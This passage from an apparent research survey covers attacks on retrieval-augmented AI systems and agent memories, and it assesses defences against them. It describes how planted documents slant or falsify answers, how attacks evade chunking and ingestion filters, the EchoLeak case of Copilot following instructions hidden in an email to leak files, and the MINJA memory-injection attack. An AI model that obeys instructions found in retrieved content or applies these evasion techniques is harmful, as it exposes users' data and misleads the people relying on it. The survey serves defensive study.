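| Contriever | 37 | 53 | 0.67–0.70 |
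| ANCE | 33–38 | 37–53 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Co-Condenser | 17–27 | 33–43 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 11–16 | 30–40 | 0.30–0.33 |

The attack got fewer documents retrieved with Qwen3, the newest of the four encoders, but many answers still changed. Some would probably have changed without the attack, because a language model can answer a contested question differently each time. In two tests of a weaker version of the attack, the desired side's share rose by only 5 to 7 points, yet 20 to 23 per cent of the answers counted as successes.

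The average shift is a better measure because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. It was about 0.46 across the tests, or 23 per cent of the scale. The paper's abstract instead describes a 50 per cent shift in opinion.

In *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers extended the attack to whole topics. They had GPT-4o write up to 40 questions on each topic, then tried to steer all the answers with the same five documents. They used a language model to work the topic's main points into each document, changing no more than about a fifth of the text, and added ten optimised tokens. With Contriever as the retriever, the share of the top three retrieved documents that supported the attacker's side rose by 22 to 26 percentage points.

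The answers' ratings changed by an average of 0.49 with Qwen2.5 as the generator and 0.48 with Llama 3.1. This average includes changes in either direction, so ordinary variation raises it. Gong and colleagues therefore subtracted the variation they measured without an attack, which left 0.26 and 0.24, about an eighth of the scale. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, achieved 0.09 and 0.10.

### True passages that all lean one way

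These attacks add unusual wording to documents, which a filter might detect. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, instead used ordinary documents that made true claims but argued for only one side. They call this attack stance poisoning. A language model wrote 588 such documents, half for each side. Two people checked 252 of them and, after resolving doubtful cases, judged that the sources supported all 252. Fact-checking individual claims would therefore not stop the attack.

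The test used 210 questions on 42 topics and a collection of about 52,000 documents. The researchers planted two to seven documents per topic, all arguing the same side. At the highest level of planting, these documents made up about half a per cent of the collection but averaged 19 per cent of the documents about each topic.

GPT-5-mini labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. Claude Opus 4.8's answers averaged 0.04 without planted documents, 0.12 with two supporting documents per topic and 0.37 with seven. An average of 0.37 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 for every 100 questions. With two and seven opposing documents per topic, the averages were −0.13 and −0.33.

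The search returned a disproportionate number of planted documents. At the highest level, supporting documents took 35 per cent of the top five places and opposing documents took 28 per cent.

### Balancing the evidence

Yang and colleagues tried to correct this with a small classifier that labels each retrieved passage as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then picks the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral passage from the top 20 results. If the top 20 has too few of one kind, it looks down to rank 50. The full method also instructs the generator to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. The table compares this method with others at the highest level of poisoning.

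| Passages given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with the instruction | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Five random passages from the top 20 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Five relevant but dissimilar passages from the top 20 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Balanced | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Balanced, with the instruction | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The instruction alone helped little, because it can't add arguments that the passages lack. Balancing accounted for most of the reduction in slant, even though the generator still received about one planted passage per question. Choosing dissimilar passages let in slightly fewer planted ones but left the answers more slanted when the attack favoured the opposing side. When the attack favoured the supporting side, the difference between the two methods was too small to be reliable. Balancing therefore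 seems to work more by ensuring that the other side is present than by keeping planted text out.

The full method also worked with four other generators, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Supporting documents had moved their averages to between 0.32 and 0.50, and the method brought them down to between 0.05 and 0.06. Without an attack, the method did not seem to make answers worse. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of the arguments at 4.5 out of 5, up from 4.0, and their accuracy hardly changed.

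An average near zero doesn't prove that each answer is balanced, since strongly supporting and strongly opposing answers would cancel out. The classifier may also be less accurate on text from other sources, because its training data came from the same sources as the test documents, although the researchers kept the test topics out of training.

These tests used questions on which both sides have real arguments, so they could not reveal another weakness of a fixed quota. If nearly all the evidence supports one answer, as it does on whether vaccines cause autism, reserving two places for each side would make a fringe view look respectable. The quota could also help an attacker, because planted passages would face little competition for the places reserved for the fringe view. A developer would therefore have to decide which questions are contested before applying the quota.

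### Effects on readers

All these researchers measured the answers and recorded in some way what the search returned, but only the two opinion-steering studies also report effects on readers. Gong and colleagues found that people's positions on controversial topics shifted by more than 16 per cent after they used a poisoned system, and Chen and colleagues report a shift of 20 per cent. These figures suggest that slanted answers can influence people, but they don't show how many people changed sides or how long the effect lasted.

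Stance poisoning could affect readers quite differently from poisoning that makes answers false, but Yang and colleagues measured its effect only on answers. A reader who checks the sources of a false answer may find the error. If the answer is true but one-sided, the sources will confirm every claim, so a careful reader who checks them may trust the answer more.

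## Which attacks survive a full pipeline, and how defences perform

In earlier experiments, most planted passages reached the generator without being chunked or reranked. Chunking and reranking stop some attacks, though neither was designed as a defence. Dedicated defences can act when a document arrives, during the search, or just before the generator answers.

### Chunking and reranking as obstacles

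Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives when the system cuts it up:

signal retention = (similarity of the best chunk) / (similarity of the whole document)

Suppose a planted document has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the employee's question about leave, but its best chunk has only 0.26. Signal retention is the chunk's similarity divided by the document's, here about 0.33. With chunks of 128 characters, three published attacks had median signal retention of 0.30 to 0.34. Rerankers reliably kept a chunk only if its signal retention was at least 0.70, so the best chunk in this example would need a similarity of at least 0.56.

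The three attacks were PoisonedRAG; Joint-GCG, which optimises its text against the retriever and generator together; and RAG Paradox, a black-box attack. Nie and colleagues also designed their own attack, CRCP, to account for chunking and reranking. Its median signal retention was 0.81. The table gives the percentage of questions that received the attacker's answer, as a range across three datasets and six generators.

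| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93 | 12–17 |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94 | 14–24 |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96 | 27–37 |
| CRCP | 90–96 | 89–96 |

These results probably overstate how much protection an ordinary pipeline gives. The chunks were 128 to 512 characters long, and 128 characters is about 20 words. Microsoft suggests chunks of 512 tokens, which is roughly 2,000 characters of English. At 512 characters, the median signal retention of the three older attacks had already risen to about 0.7. A PoisonedRAG passage, with its copied question and short claim, would fit whole into a chunk of that size.

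PoisonedRAG's low signal retention is also hard to explain. A copied question usually fits into 128 characters, so the chunk that contains it should be very close to the original question. The fall to 12–17 per cent is surprising too, because rerankers favour passages that answer the question directly, as PoisonedRAG's claims do. Chunking may have caused much of the fall by cutting the claim away from the question, but the test added chunking and reranking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

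CRCP makes each part of a document understandable on its own, so that any chunk resembles the question and answers it. It also checks that the text still works when the chunk boundaries move. The attacker has to know the question and needs either the reranker's scores or open models similar to the target's, but doesn't need to know the exact chunk size. With 128-character chunks, CRCP still succeeded for 80 to 86 per cent of questions. Late chunking lowered that to 70 to 77 per cent.

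The paper is less reliable on why CRCP works, because its text and table disagree. For removing the part of the method that keeps each chunk coherent, the loss is 19 percentage points in the text but 49 in the table. For the part that handles shifting cuts between chunks, it is 11 points in the text and 31 in the table. The reranking part is described in the text as the most important, although the table shows a larger loss for coherence.

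Four defences reduced CRCP's success rate only to between 65 and 86 per cent. Two of them, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, search for suspicious groups of vectors, but CRCP needs just one passage at the top of the reranked results, so there may be no group to find.

Nie and colleagues tested only embedding search. Adding keyword search should help against optimised gibberish, which keyword search never retrieved in Zhong and colleagues' tests. It would probably do little against a passage that copies the question, which matches the question's words as well as its meaning.

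### Filters that check documents on arrival

A filter at ingestion decides whether to accept a document before anyone can retrieve it. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested their own filter for catching hubs. It counts how many of a stored set of 5,570 test questions would have the new document in their top ten results, and rejects the document if the share is unusually high. They set the threshold so that the filter rejected 1 per cent of harmless documents.

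A document aimed at one question can pass this filter because few other questions retrieve it. In a collection of 100,000 documents, the filter accepted a document with the same vector as its target question for 51 per cent of questions. It did so more often for unusual questions, which have few test questions near them. When the filter rejected the document, moving its vector slightly away from the average question usually got it accepted, and the new vector's cosine similarity with the target was still about 0.99.

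An attacker who wants to control the whole answer can add ten such documents. Pathak and Sharma first placed ten vectors around each target question, each with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the question. A similarity of about 0.68 was enough to enter the top ten, so the planted vectors filled all ten places, and the filter accepted nearly all of them. They then wrote documents in ordinary text, consisting of the question's words and a false claim. These documents also filled all ten places, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated the claim for 88 per cent of the target questions, compared with none without the attack.

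The text closely resembles PoisonedRAG's, and the attack plants as many passages as the system retrieves. The claim was a meaningless code presented as the correct answer, which makes success easy to count. But the generator received no competing evidence, so the 88 per cent shows how readily a small model repeats a claim that appears in all its passages. The system also had no reranker. The more important finding is that the filter let everything through.

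A filter that uses perplexity to detect unnatural text did no better. It flagged none of the planted documents, whose median perplexity was 33, compared with 41 for ordinary documents.

Pathak and Sharma then had the filter examine documents that arrived together. One check looked for groups of very similar documents and caught the original attack every time. When the attacker spread the ten vectors further apart, they passed this check and still took all ten places. A second check looked for documents that the same test questions would retrieve. Together, the checks reduced the attacker's share to 4.5 places. Stricter thresholds did not lower it further, even when the researchers allowed false alarms on 10 per cent of legitimate groups.

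The number of places the attacker keeps depends heavily on the set-up. In a later comparison of five encoders, with new test questions and thresholds, the attacker kept 7.6 to 9.3 places. With the encoder that had earlier left the attacker 4.5 places, the figure was now 8.8. The checks add only about 10 per cent to the time needed to insert a document, but they have to be run on all the new documents together. If a large store is split across machines and each checks only the documents added to it, an attacker can avoid detection by getting no more than one document onto each machine.

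### What the limit on ingestion filters assumes

Pathak and Sharma argue that no better filter of this kind would solve the problem. Let A be the distribution of groups of documents that the attack produces, and B the distribution of legitimate groups. Then for any filter,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(A, B)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. "The filter raises an alarm" is one such event, so its probability cannot differ between A and B by more than TV. If TV were 0.1, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could catch at most 11 per cent of attacks.

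This inequality holds for any two distributions, so the conclusion depends on whether TV is close to zero. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate uploads. It separated attacks from ordinary uploads perfectly, and failed only against uploads they had made by placing groups of real documents' vectors in the sparsely covered regions that the attack uses. They argue that someone adding documents on a niche subject would produce the same pattern.

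When the legitimate uploads included these niche groups, the classifier caught 4.2 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flagged the niche groups almost as often, at 3.8 per cent. Since it hardly ever flagged other legitimate uploads, the niche groups must have made up roughly a quarter of the legitimate total. If they made up less than 1 per cent, the classifier could flag all of them, stay within its false-alarm limit and catch nearly all attacks. Such a filter's performance therefore depends on how often real users upload this material, which the study did not measure.

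A classifier's results can only set a lower bound on TV, so its failure to find a difference also doesn't show that TV is close to zero. Pathak and Sharma treat this failure as a limit on every possible filter, which goes further than the evidence.

The argument covers only filters that use the new documents' vectors and a fixed set of test questions. Other filters can read the text, compare it with existing documents or check who uploaded it, so the abstract's claim that coordinated attacks defeat every ingestion-time filter is too broad. But checking text is harder than checking vectors, because the filter has to recognise a false claim in a normal sentence.

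### Watching what people ask

Users' questions provide information that isn't available to a filter at ingestion. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that counts how many of a question's top ten documents are new, and how many different questions retrieve the same new group. If a company publishes a new leave policy, many different employee questions will retrieve it, whereas ten documents planted to target one question will come up for almost nothing else.

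The researchers added 300 legitimate groups of new documents and attacks on 300 questions. The detector caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It raised no alarm for the 714 harmless questions that retrieved new legitimate documents.

However, the defence was not tested against an attacker who was trying to avoid it. Pathak and Sharma list four ways to avoid it but tested none of them. The attacker could aim at popular questions and accept fewer places, spread the documents over several popular questions, wait until the documents no longer count as new, or send fake questions to create demand. Waiting seems especially easy, since it only takes time. The ingestion filters did face an attacker who adjusted to them, so the difference between 4.2 and 100 per cent is weak evidence of how the two defences would compare in use.

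The detector may also raise more false alarms on small collections than it did in the test. A new page on an obscure rule may interest only one employee, a pattern much like that of an attack. The first question about any new page can look like one too, because the system has no history of demand for that page yet. The operator must also keep a record of users' questions, which may be sensitive.

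### Defences inside the retriever

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two methods for weakening the effect of text added to a document to get it retrieved. Both rely on the idea that a relevant document usually stays relevant when part of it is missing, while a planted one may depend on a few words to be retrieved.

RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, encodes them separately and averages the vectors of every combination of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document gets ten averaged vectors. The system runs ten searches, one for each combination, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Averaging dilutes the influence of a fragment that contains optimised text.

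The researchers assume that a combination is compromised only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. If p fragments are poisoned, the number of compromised combinations is

C(N, k) − C(N − p, k) − p × C(N − p, k − 1)

With two poisoned fragments out of five, this gives 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 combinations, which the other seven outvote. With three poisoned fragments it gives 7, so the protection is no longer guaranteed.

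RAGMask works on the search results, hiding a few tokens of each retrieved document at a time and measuring the document's similarity to the question again. If the similarity drops by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes those tokens. It then ranks the cleaned documents and passes on the best. This takes far more computation for each question. With 200-token documents and a ten-token mask, the encoder has to process 20 versions of each document, or 400 versions for 20 candidates.

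In the tests, attackers altered random irrelevant documents so that a chosen question would retrieve them. Across four encoders, four attacks and two datasets, at least one of these documents reached the results for 10 to 95 per cent of questions. The RAGPart defence reduced this to 0–14 per cent, and the RAGMask defence to 0–9 per cent.

Both methods also made ordinary searches considerably worse, although Pathmanathan and colleagues call the loss minimal. The table shows the percentage of questions from Natural Questions for which the system found at least one correct document.

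| Encoder | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 | 54 | 69 |
| ANCE | 55 | 18 | 35 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 | 76 | 80 |
| GTE-large | 69 | 49 | 59 |

RAGMask's figures here come from masks of one token, while its attack results come from masks of ten, so they don't show the effects on ordinary searches and on attacks at the same setting. A separate test on a financial dataset measured both together. With a strict threshold, RAGMask cut an attack's success from 95 to 7 per cent, but the share of questions with a right document fell from 74 to 66 per cent. A looser threshold kept that share at 73 per cent but let 28 per cent of attacks through. The loosest setting that still stopped many attacks didn't harm ordinary searches, but attacks succeeded for 49 per cent of questions.

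The tests cover only irrelevant documents that an attacker has made retrievable. A false passage on the right subject needs no added text to be retrieved, because it matches the query through the same words a true passage would use. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain, and concede that their methods can't stop it. This is a serious gap, because PoisonedRAG's false claims changed most answers even when the question wasn't copied into the passage.

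None of the attacks were designed to defeat RAGPart or RAGMask either. An attacker who knew about RAGPart could try to make every fragment relevant, much as CRCP does with chunks.

### Tracing the words that drive an answer

A defence can also examine how the retrieved passages affect the generator. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a method called TRACE. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the generator will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with the internal vector xᵢ,

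influence = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖

where y is that opening phrase, x is the text the model reads, and the gradient ∇ shows how the probability responds to small changes in xᵢ. TRACE collects the most influential words from each passage, leaving out common words and words from the question. It keeps those that recur in several passages, then repeats the measurement with each remaining word or phrase as the target. If influential words recur again, it raises an alarm.

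The method suits attacks that plant several passages with the same false answer. If all five retrieved passages say that employees can carry over 30 days, "30" will probably stand out in each. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against PoisonedRAG, with five passages planted and five retrieved. At a balanced setting, it detected 88 per cent of attacks and identified at least part of the attacker's answer for 81 per cent. It also raised false alarms on 13 per cent of harmless questions. A check took about one second with two of the generators and nine with the third.

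But true answers can also recur. For 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate across three generators was 39 per cent. The sample is small, but the problem is inherent in TRACE because it detects agreement rather than falsehood.

False alarms would also far outnumber real ones where attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, a detection rate of 88 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent give nearly 150 false alarms for each real one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step, not as an automatic block. The method needs the generator's gradients, which users of a commercial model normally can't obtain, and it is not meant for single-passage attacks such as ToxicRAG.

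### Answering from each passage separately

TRACE treats agreement among passages as suspicious, but another family of defences relies on it. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the generator answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can affect only the answer generated from it, so a few planted passages cannot control the result. This makes it possible to prove that an attack with fewer than a certain number of passages will fail. ReliabilityRAG, a later defence for web search, also has a proof of robustness.

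Such a guarantee depends on how many of the retrieved passages are correct and how many are planted, as a simple vote shows. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Four state the correct limit of five days, three planted ones say 30 and three don't mention a limit. The correct answer wins by four votes to three. If one more planted passage replaces a correct one, the false answer wins by four votes to three.

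The correct passages therefore have to outnumber the planted ones among the passages that give an answer. A popular fact on the web may meet this condition because many pages repeat it, but a staff handbook may state the carry-over rule only once, and then one planted passage produces a tie and two produce a false answer. So private collections, where the model can't rely on what it learned in training, may get the least protection.

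Pathak and Sharma point out that their attack breaks the assumption completely by taking all ten places. The emoticon attack also broke it by taking all five places, and Robust-RAG usually gave the attacker's answer. The proof doesn't cover such cases.

Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise two other requirements. Each useful passage has to answer the question by itself, which fails for questions like those in HotpotQA that need facts from more than one article. The generator also has to run once for every passage, so ten passages require ten answers before the system can combine them. Their own methods avoid these repeated runs but have no comparable defence against false passages on the right subject.

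### Search that can report finding nothing

Retrieval can go wrong simply because the collection doesn't contain the answer. The search still returns the passages closest to the query, and the generator may take an answer from one of them. A search tool could instead report that it found nothing reliable.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested how models respond to such a message. They used 557 questions and a collection of 21 million passages, from which they removed every passage that contained the answer. The search used BM25, the keyword method, and the models saw only the passages it returned or the message. Because the researchers knew the answers were missing, they could make the tool refuse every time. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model said it didn't know, averaged over two datasets.

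| Model | Normal search | Normal search, with an instruction in the system prompt | Refusal with an explanation | Refusal that also suggests answering "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | not tested | 1 | 5 |

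The tool's message worked very well for the two Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku. Sonnet and Opus, the strongest models tested, usually answered from memory instead. After an explained refusal, they answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly but gave a wrong or evasive answer to about 43 per cent. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence worked better for them than the tool's message, though they still answered most questions.

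Answering from memory can be reasonable for questions about public facts, but it is much riskier for questions about something like a company's own leave policy, which the model never learned. These tests used questions based on Wikipedia, so they don't show whether Sonnet and Opus would also ignore a refusal about private documents.

Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, behaved worst. Its training rewarded only correct answers, never "unknown". In 72 per cent of the wrong answers it gave after refusals, its reasoning described a search result it had never received.

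The message has to replace the irrelevant passages. When the tool showed the passages with a low-confidence warning, Haiku and Qwen3-8B said they didn't know the answer to 24 per cent of questions, compared with 21 per cent without the warning. The passages apparently influenced the models more than the warning did.

A real search tool must also detect when it has failed, which is much harder. The researchers tested several detectors with Qwen3-8B. A simple one based on search scores, set to refuse no more than 5 per cent of answerable questions, refused at least once for only 16 per cent of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37 per cent of those from HotpotQA. A language model that judged every passage reached 61 and 71 per cent, but it also refused for 28 and 36 per cent of the answerable questions. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that, for models that follow the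 message, the detector is what limits the benefit.

A detector for embedding search would need its own test, since cosine similarities behave differently from keyword scores. For example, if unrelated passages in a store have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a fixed minimum of 0.4 would hardly ever cause a refusal. A detector that looks for missing answers would also probably let a good crafted passage through, because the passage appears to answer the question.

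### Checking where text and vectors come from

Source checks limit who can supply text, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A company could let only its personnel department add documents to the handbook collection, and keep customer reviews and support tickets in another. If the assistant answered questions about leave by searching only the handbook collection, a planted review could not affect the answer, however close its vector was to the question's.

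Such permissions would stop many published attacks, which require the attacker to add a document. They are harder to apply when a system has to search public pages or a wiki that many people edit. Pathak and Sharma note that these open channels usually lack a way to verify identity. An attacker may also spread documents over several accounts, which weakens any limit on how much one account can add. Trusted authors can also make mistakes or lose control of their accounts.

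Vectors need a separate check because an attacker with write access to the store can change a vector without touching its text. In a signing scheme such as VectorPin, the system that computes an embedding can attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature covers the text, the vector and the encoder's name, changing any of them invalidates it. A signature check would also reject planted vectors, such as the hubs of Li and colleagues, if the attacker could write to the store but did not have the key.

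A signature does not show whether the text is true. If someone posts a false passage through a normal channel, the system will compute its vector and sign it like any other. Signatures also give little protection against someone who publishes a dataset with planted vectors, because that person can sign the whole file. A developer would still have to recompute a sample of the vectors.

A single false passage that is on topic and written in normal language gets past most of these defences because it is not a hub or part of a group, contains no strange tokens and has a genuine vector. Source permissions can keep it out, and comparing answers from separate passages can outvote it if enough true passages are available. The table lists the defences by stage. It omits hub detectors that scan the store, evidence balancing, and filters on harmful requests or answers, which address other problems.

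| Stage and defence | Distortion it can stop | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ingestion: source permissions | Text from people without permission to add it | Slower publishing and a system for verifying identity | Mistaken or compromised trusted authors; open web search |
| Ingestion: hub filter with group checks | Documents close to many questions, and tight groups | About 10 per cent more insertion time for the group checks | Ordinary-looking documents spread around one question |
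| Storage: signed vectors | Vectors changed or added without the key | Managing keys and checking signatures | False text that the system itself encoded and signed |
| Search: RAGPart | Irrelevant documents altered to be retrieved | Ten vectors per document; right documents found for 16 to 37 per cent fewer questions, in points | False passages on the right subject |
| Search: RAGMask | Irrelevant documents altered to be retrieved | Many encoder passes per question; a loss of 9 to 20 points | False passages on the right subject |
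| Search: demand detector | New groups of documents that serve one question | Records of users' questions and upload dates | Slow uploads and fake questions, neither yet tested |
| Search: reporting that nothing was found | Irrelevant results when the answer is missing | Refusals of answerable questions | Models that answer from memory; convincing planted passages |
| After search: chunking and reranking | Attacks that depend on a document staying whole | One reranker pass per candidate | Text in which every chunk answers the question |
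| Before the answer: TRACE | The same false answer in several passages | One to nine seconds per question and access to gradients | Single planted passages; false alarms when true passages agree |
| Generation: separate answers for each passage | A minority of planted passages | One run of the generator per passage | A planted majority; questions that need several passages together |

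## What has been seen in deployed systems

When a commercial product gives a bad answer, outsiders have to infer from the answer whether the search ranked the wrong text first, the source was wrong, or the model followed retrieved instructions it should have ignored.

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, repeated a joke about putting glue on pizza as cooking advice. The joke was relevant to the query, so the ranking may have worked as intended, but the source was unreliable and the model didn't identify it as a joke. Web search combines many ranking signals, so an outsider can't tell from the answer whether embeddings helped select the joke.

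### An email written to be retrieved

The link to embeddings is clearer in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails and files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. The attack had four steps:

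1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search returns the email.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential text from the company's files into the address of an image.
4. The employee's software requests the image, which delivers the text to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click anything. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the image address ran through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the rules against outside addresses did not block it.

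The second step depends on retrieval, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. The security company Checkmarx describes Aim Labs' solution, "RAG spraying", as filling the vector search space with malicious text. The attacker sends several emails on different subjects, or one very long email that covers many. If the system splits the long email into chunks, it can have the same effect as many separately crafted passages.

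In Ben-Tov and Sharif's laboratory tests, passages designed to match any question did poorly, but they competed with millions of others. A mailbox holds far fewer passages, and an attacker can guess many of the topics an employee will ask about, such as leave, expenses or a current project.

EchoLeak therefore combined a ranking failure with a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a gap in the address rules let the data out. The description of spraying implies that Copilot used embedding search, but the outside researchers who wrote it could not see how Copilot ranked the mailbox. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production AI system. Researchers found the flaw and demonstrated the theft, so the case is evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, not that criminals had exploited it.

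### Links that plant a recommendation

Many assistants save facts between conversations, such as a user's preferred writing style. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add themselves to these memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and in emails. Each button is a link that opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole advertisements.

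Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of links from email traffic and counted 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners can download ready-made code for the buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The planted text arrived as part of the user's own prompt and no search selected it, so this wasn't a ranking failure. The error was that the assistant treated the instruction as something the user wanted. Microsoft's account doesn't mention embeddings.

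Embeddings could still affect when a planted memory is used. Some systems store memories as vectors and retrieve the ones closest to a new question, so a planted memory about accounting software would come up mainly in conversations about accounting. Other systems load every saved fact into every prompt, so the planted memory could influence any answer. Microsoft describes Copilot's memories as a list of saved facts but doesn't say how Copilot chooses among them.

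The 50 prompts are attempts, which may or may not have worked. Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

Some agents also keep their past tasks as examples. Each record holds an earlier question and the reasoning that the agent wrote for it. For a new question q, the agent retrieves the k records with the most similar questions and reads

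(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

where R₁ to Rₖ are the stored pieces of reasoning. It then writes its own reasoning for q, guided by these examples. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can poison such a store without being able to edit it. They call the attack MINJA.

Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent looks up B and saves the question and its reasoning to memory. The attacker then asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent still switches to B, because it now retrieves the earlier entry as an example. After several rounds the claim is gone, and the memory contains an ordinary question about A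 with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the search finds that entry.

The researchers tested the attack on three research agents, which retrieved records by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In the table, "stored" is the percentage of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the reasoning the attacker wanted, and "triggered" is the percentage of other users' later questions that led to that reasoning.

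| Task | Model | Stored | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up patients | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Looking up medication | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 |

The averages are 98.2 and 76.8 per cent. The choice of encoder made little difference in a test of six on the medical agent.

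The attack needs a memory that different users share. A hospital might well have one, because colleagues ask similar questions. Dong and colleagues also cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone" as evidence that users share memories, but that setting concerns the use of conversations for training and doesn't let one person's assistant search another's memories. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over an account.

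The attacker's records also made up much of the store. In the patient test, the attacker started from 15 questions and shortened the claim four times for each. If the agent saved every version, the store held 75 of the attacker's records and 54 harmless ones. In tests on three of the patients, the attack's success rate fell from 69 per cent with 25 harmless questions to 31 per cent with 100. The paper suggests that questions about patients are short and similar, so a doctor's question about patient A also retrieves records about other patients. For medication and shopping, 100 harmless questions hardly reduced the attack's success.

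### The attack against a store already in use

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions, with few legitimate memories in the store. They repeated the attack on a medical agent with 50 versions of the false claim. The table shows the percentage of attacks that made the agent use the wrong patient's data.

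| Memories already stored | Memories retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| Six | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Six | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| Six | 10 | 38 | 27 |

Six ordinary memories, two of them about the targeted patient, stopped nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved three memories at a time. Retrieving more made the attack stronger, the opposite of what Zou and colleagues found with planted passages. This is probably because the store was so small. In the tests with five and ten retrieved memories, the attacker asked four poisoned questions, so the store would have held about ten records. Retrieving ten would then have returned everything, including records that had ranked too low to be retrieved before.

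These results aren't a direct check on MINJA. Its main tests already mixed the attacker's questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones, so the empty store was an easier target than the one Dong and colleagues used. But Sunil and colleagues gave their attacker only two to four questions, far fewer than in MINJA, and used only one pair of patients.

They also replaced embeddings with edit distance, the minimum number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This heavily penalises added text. Adding a 100-character sentence to a record's question puts it at least 100 edits from the original, though its embedding may still be close. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence about agents that search by embedding.

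The attack's difficulty depends on how many legitimate records are about as close to the doctor's question as the planted ones, because the agent reads only the few closest records. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but that many records wouldn't protect a patient if hardly any legitimate ones resembled the question.

Filters for poisoned memories have had mixed results. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions. A prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient data but none of the attacks on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 of the patient-data attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. Sunil and colleagues filtered new memories by giving each one a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate memories, leaving the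 store empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious.

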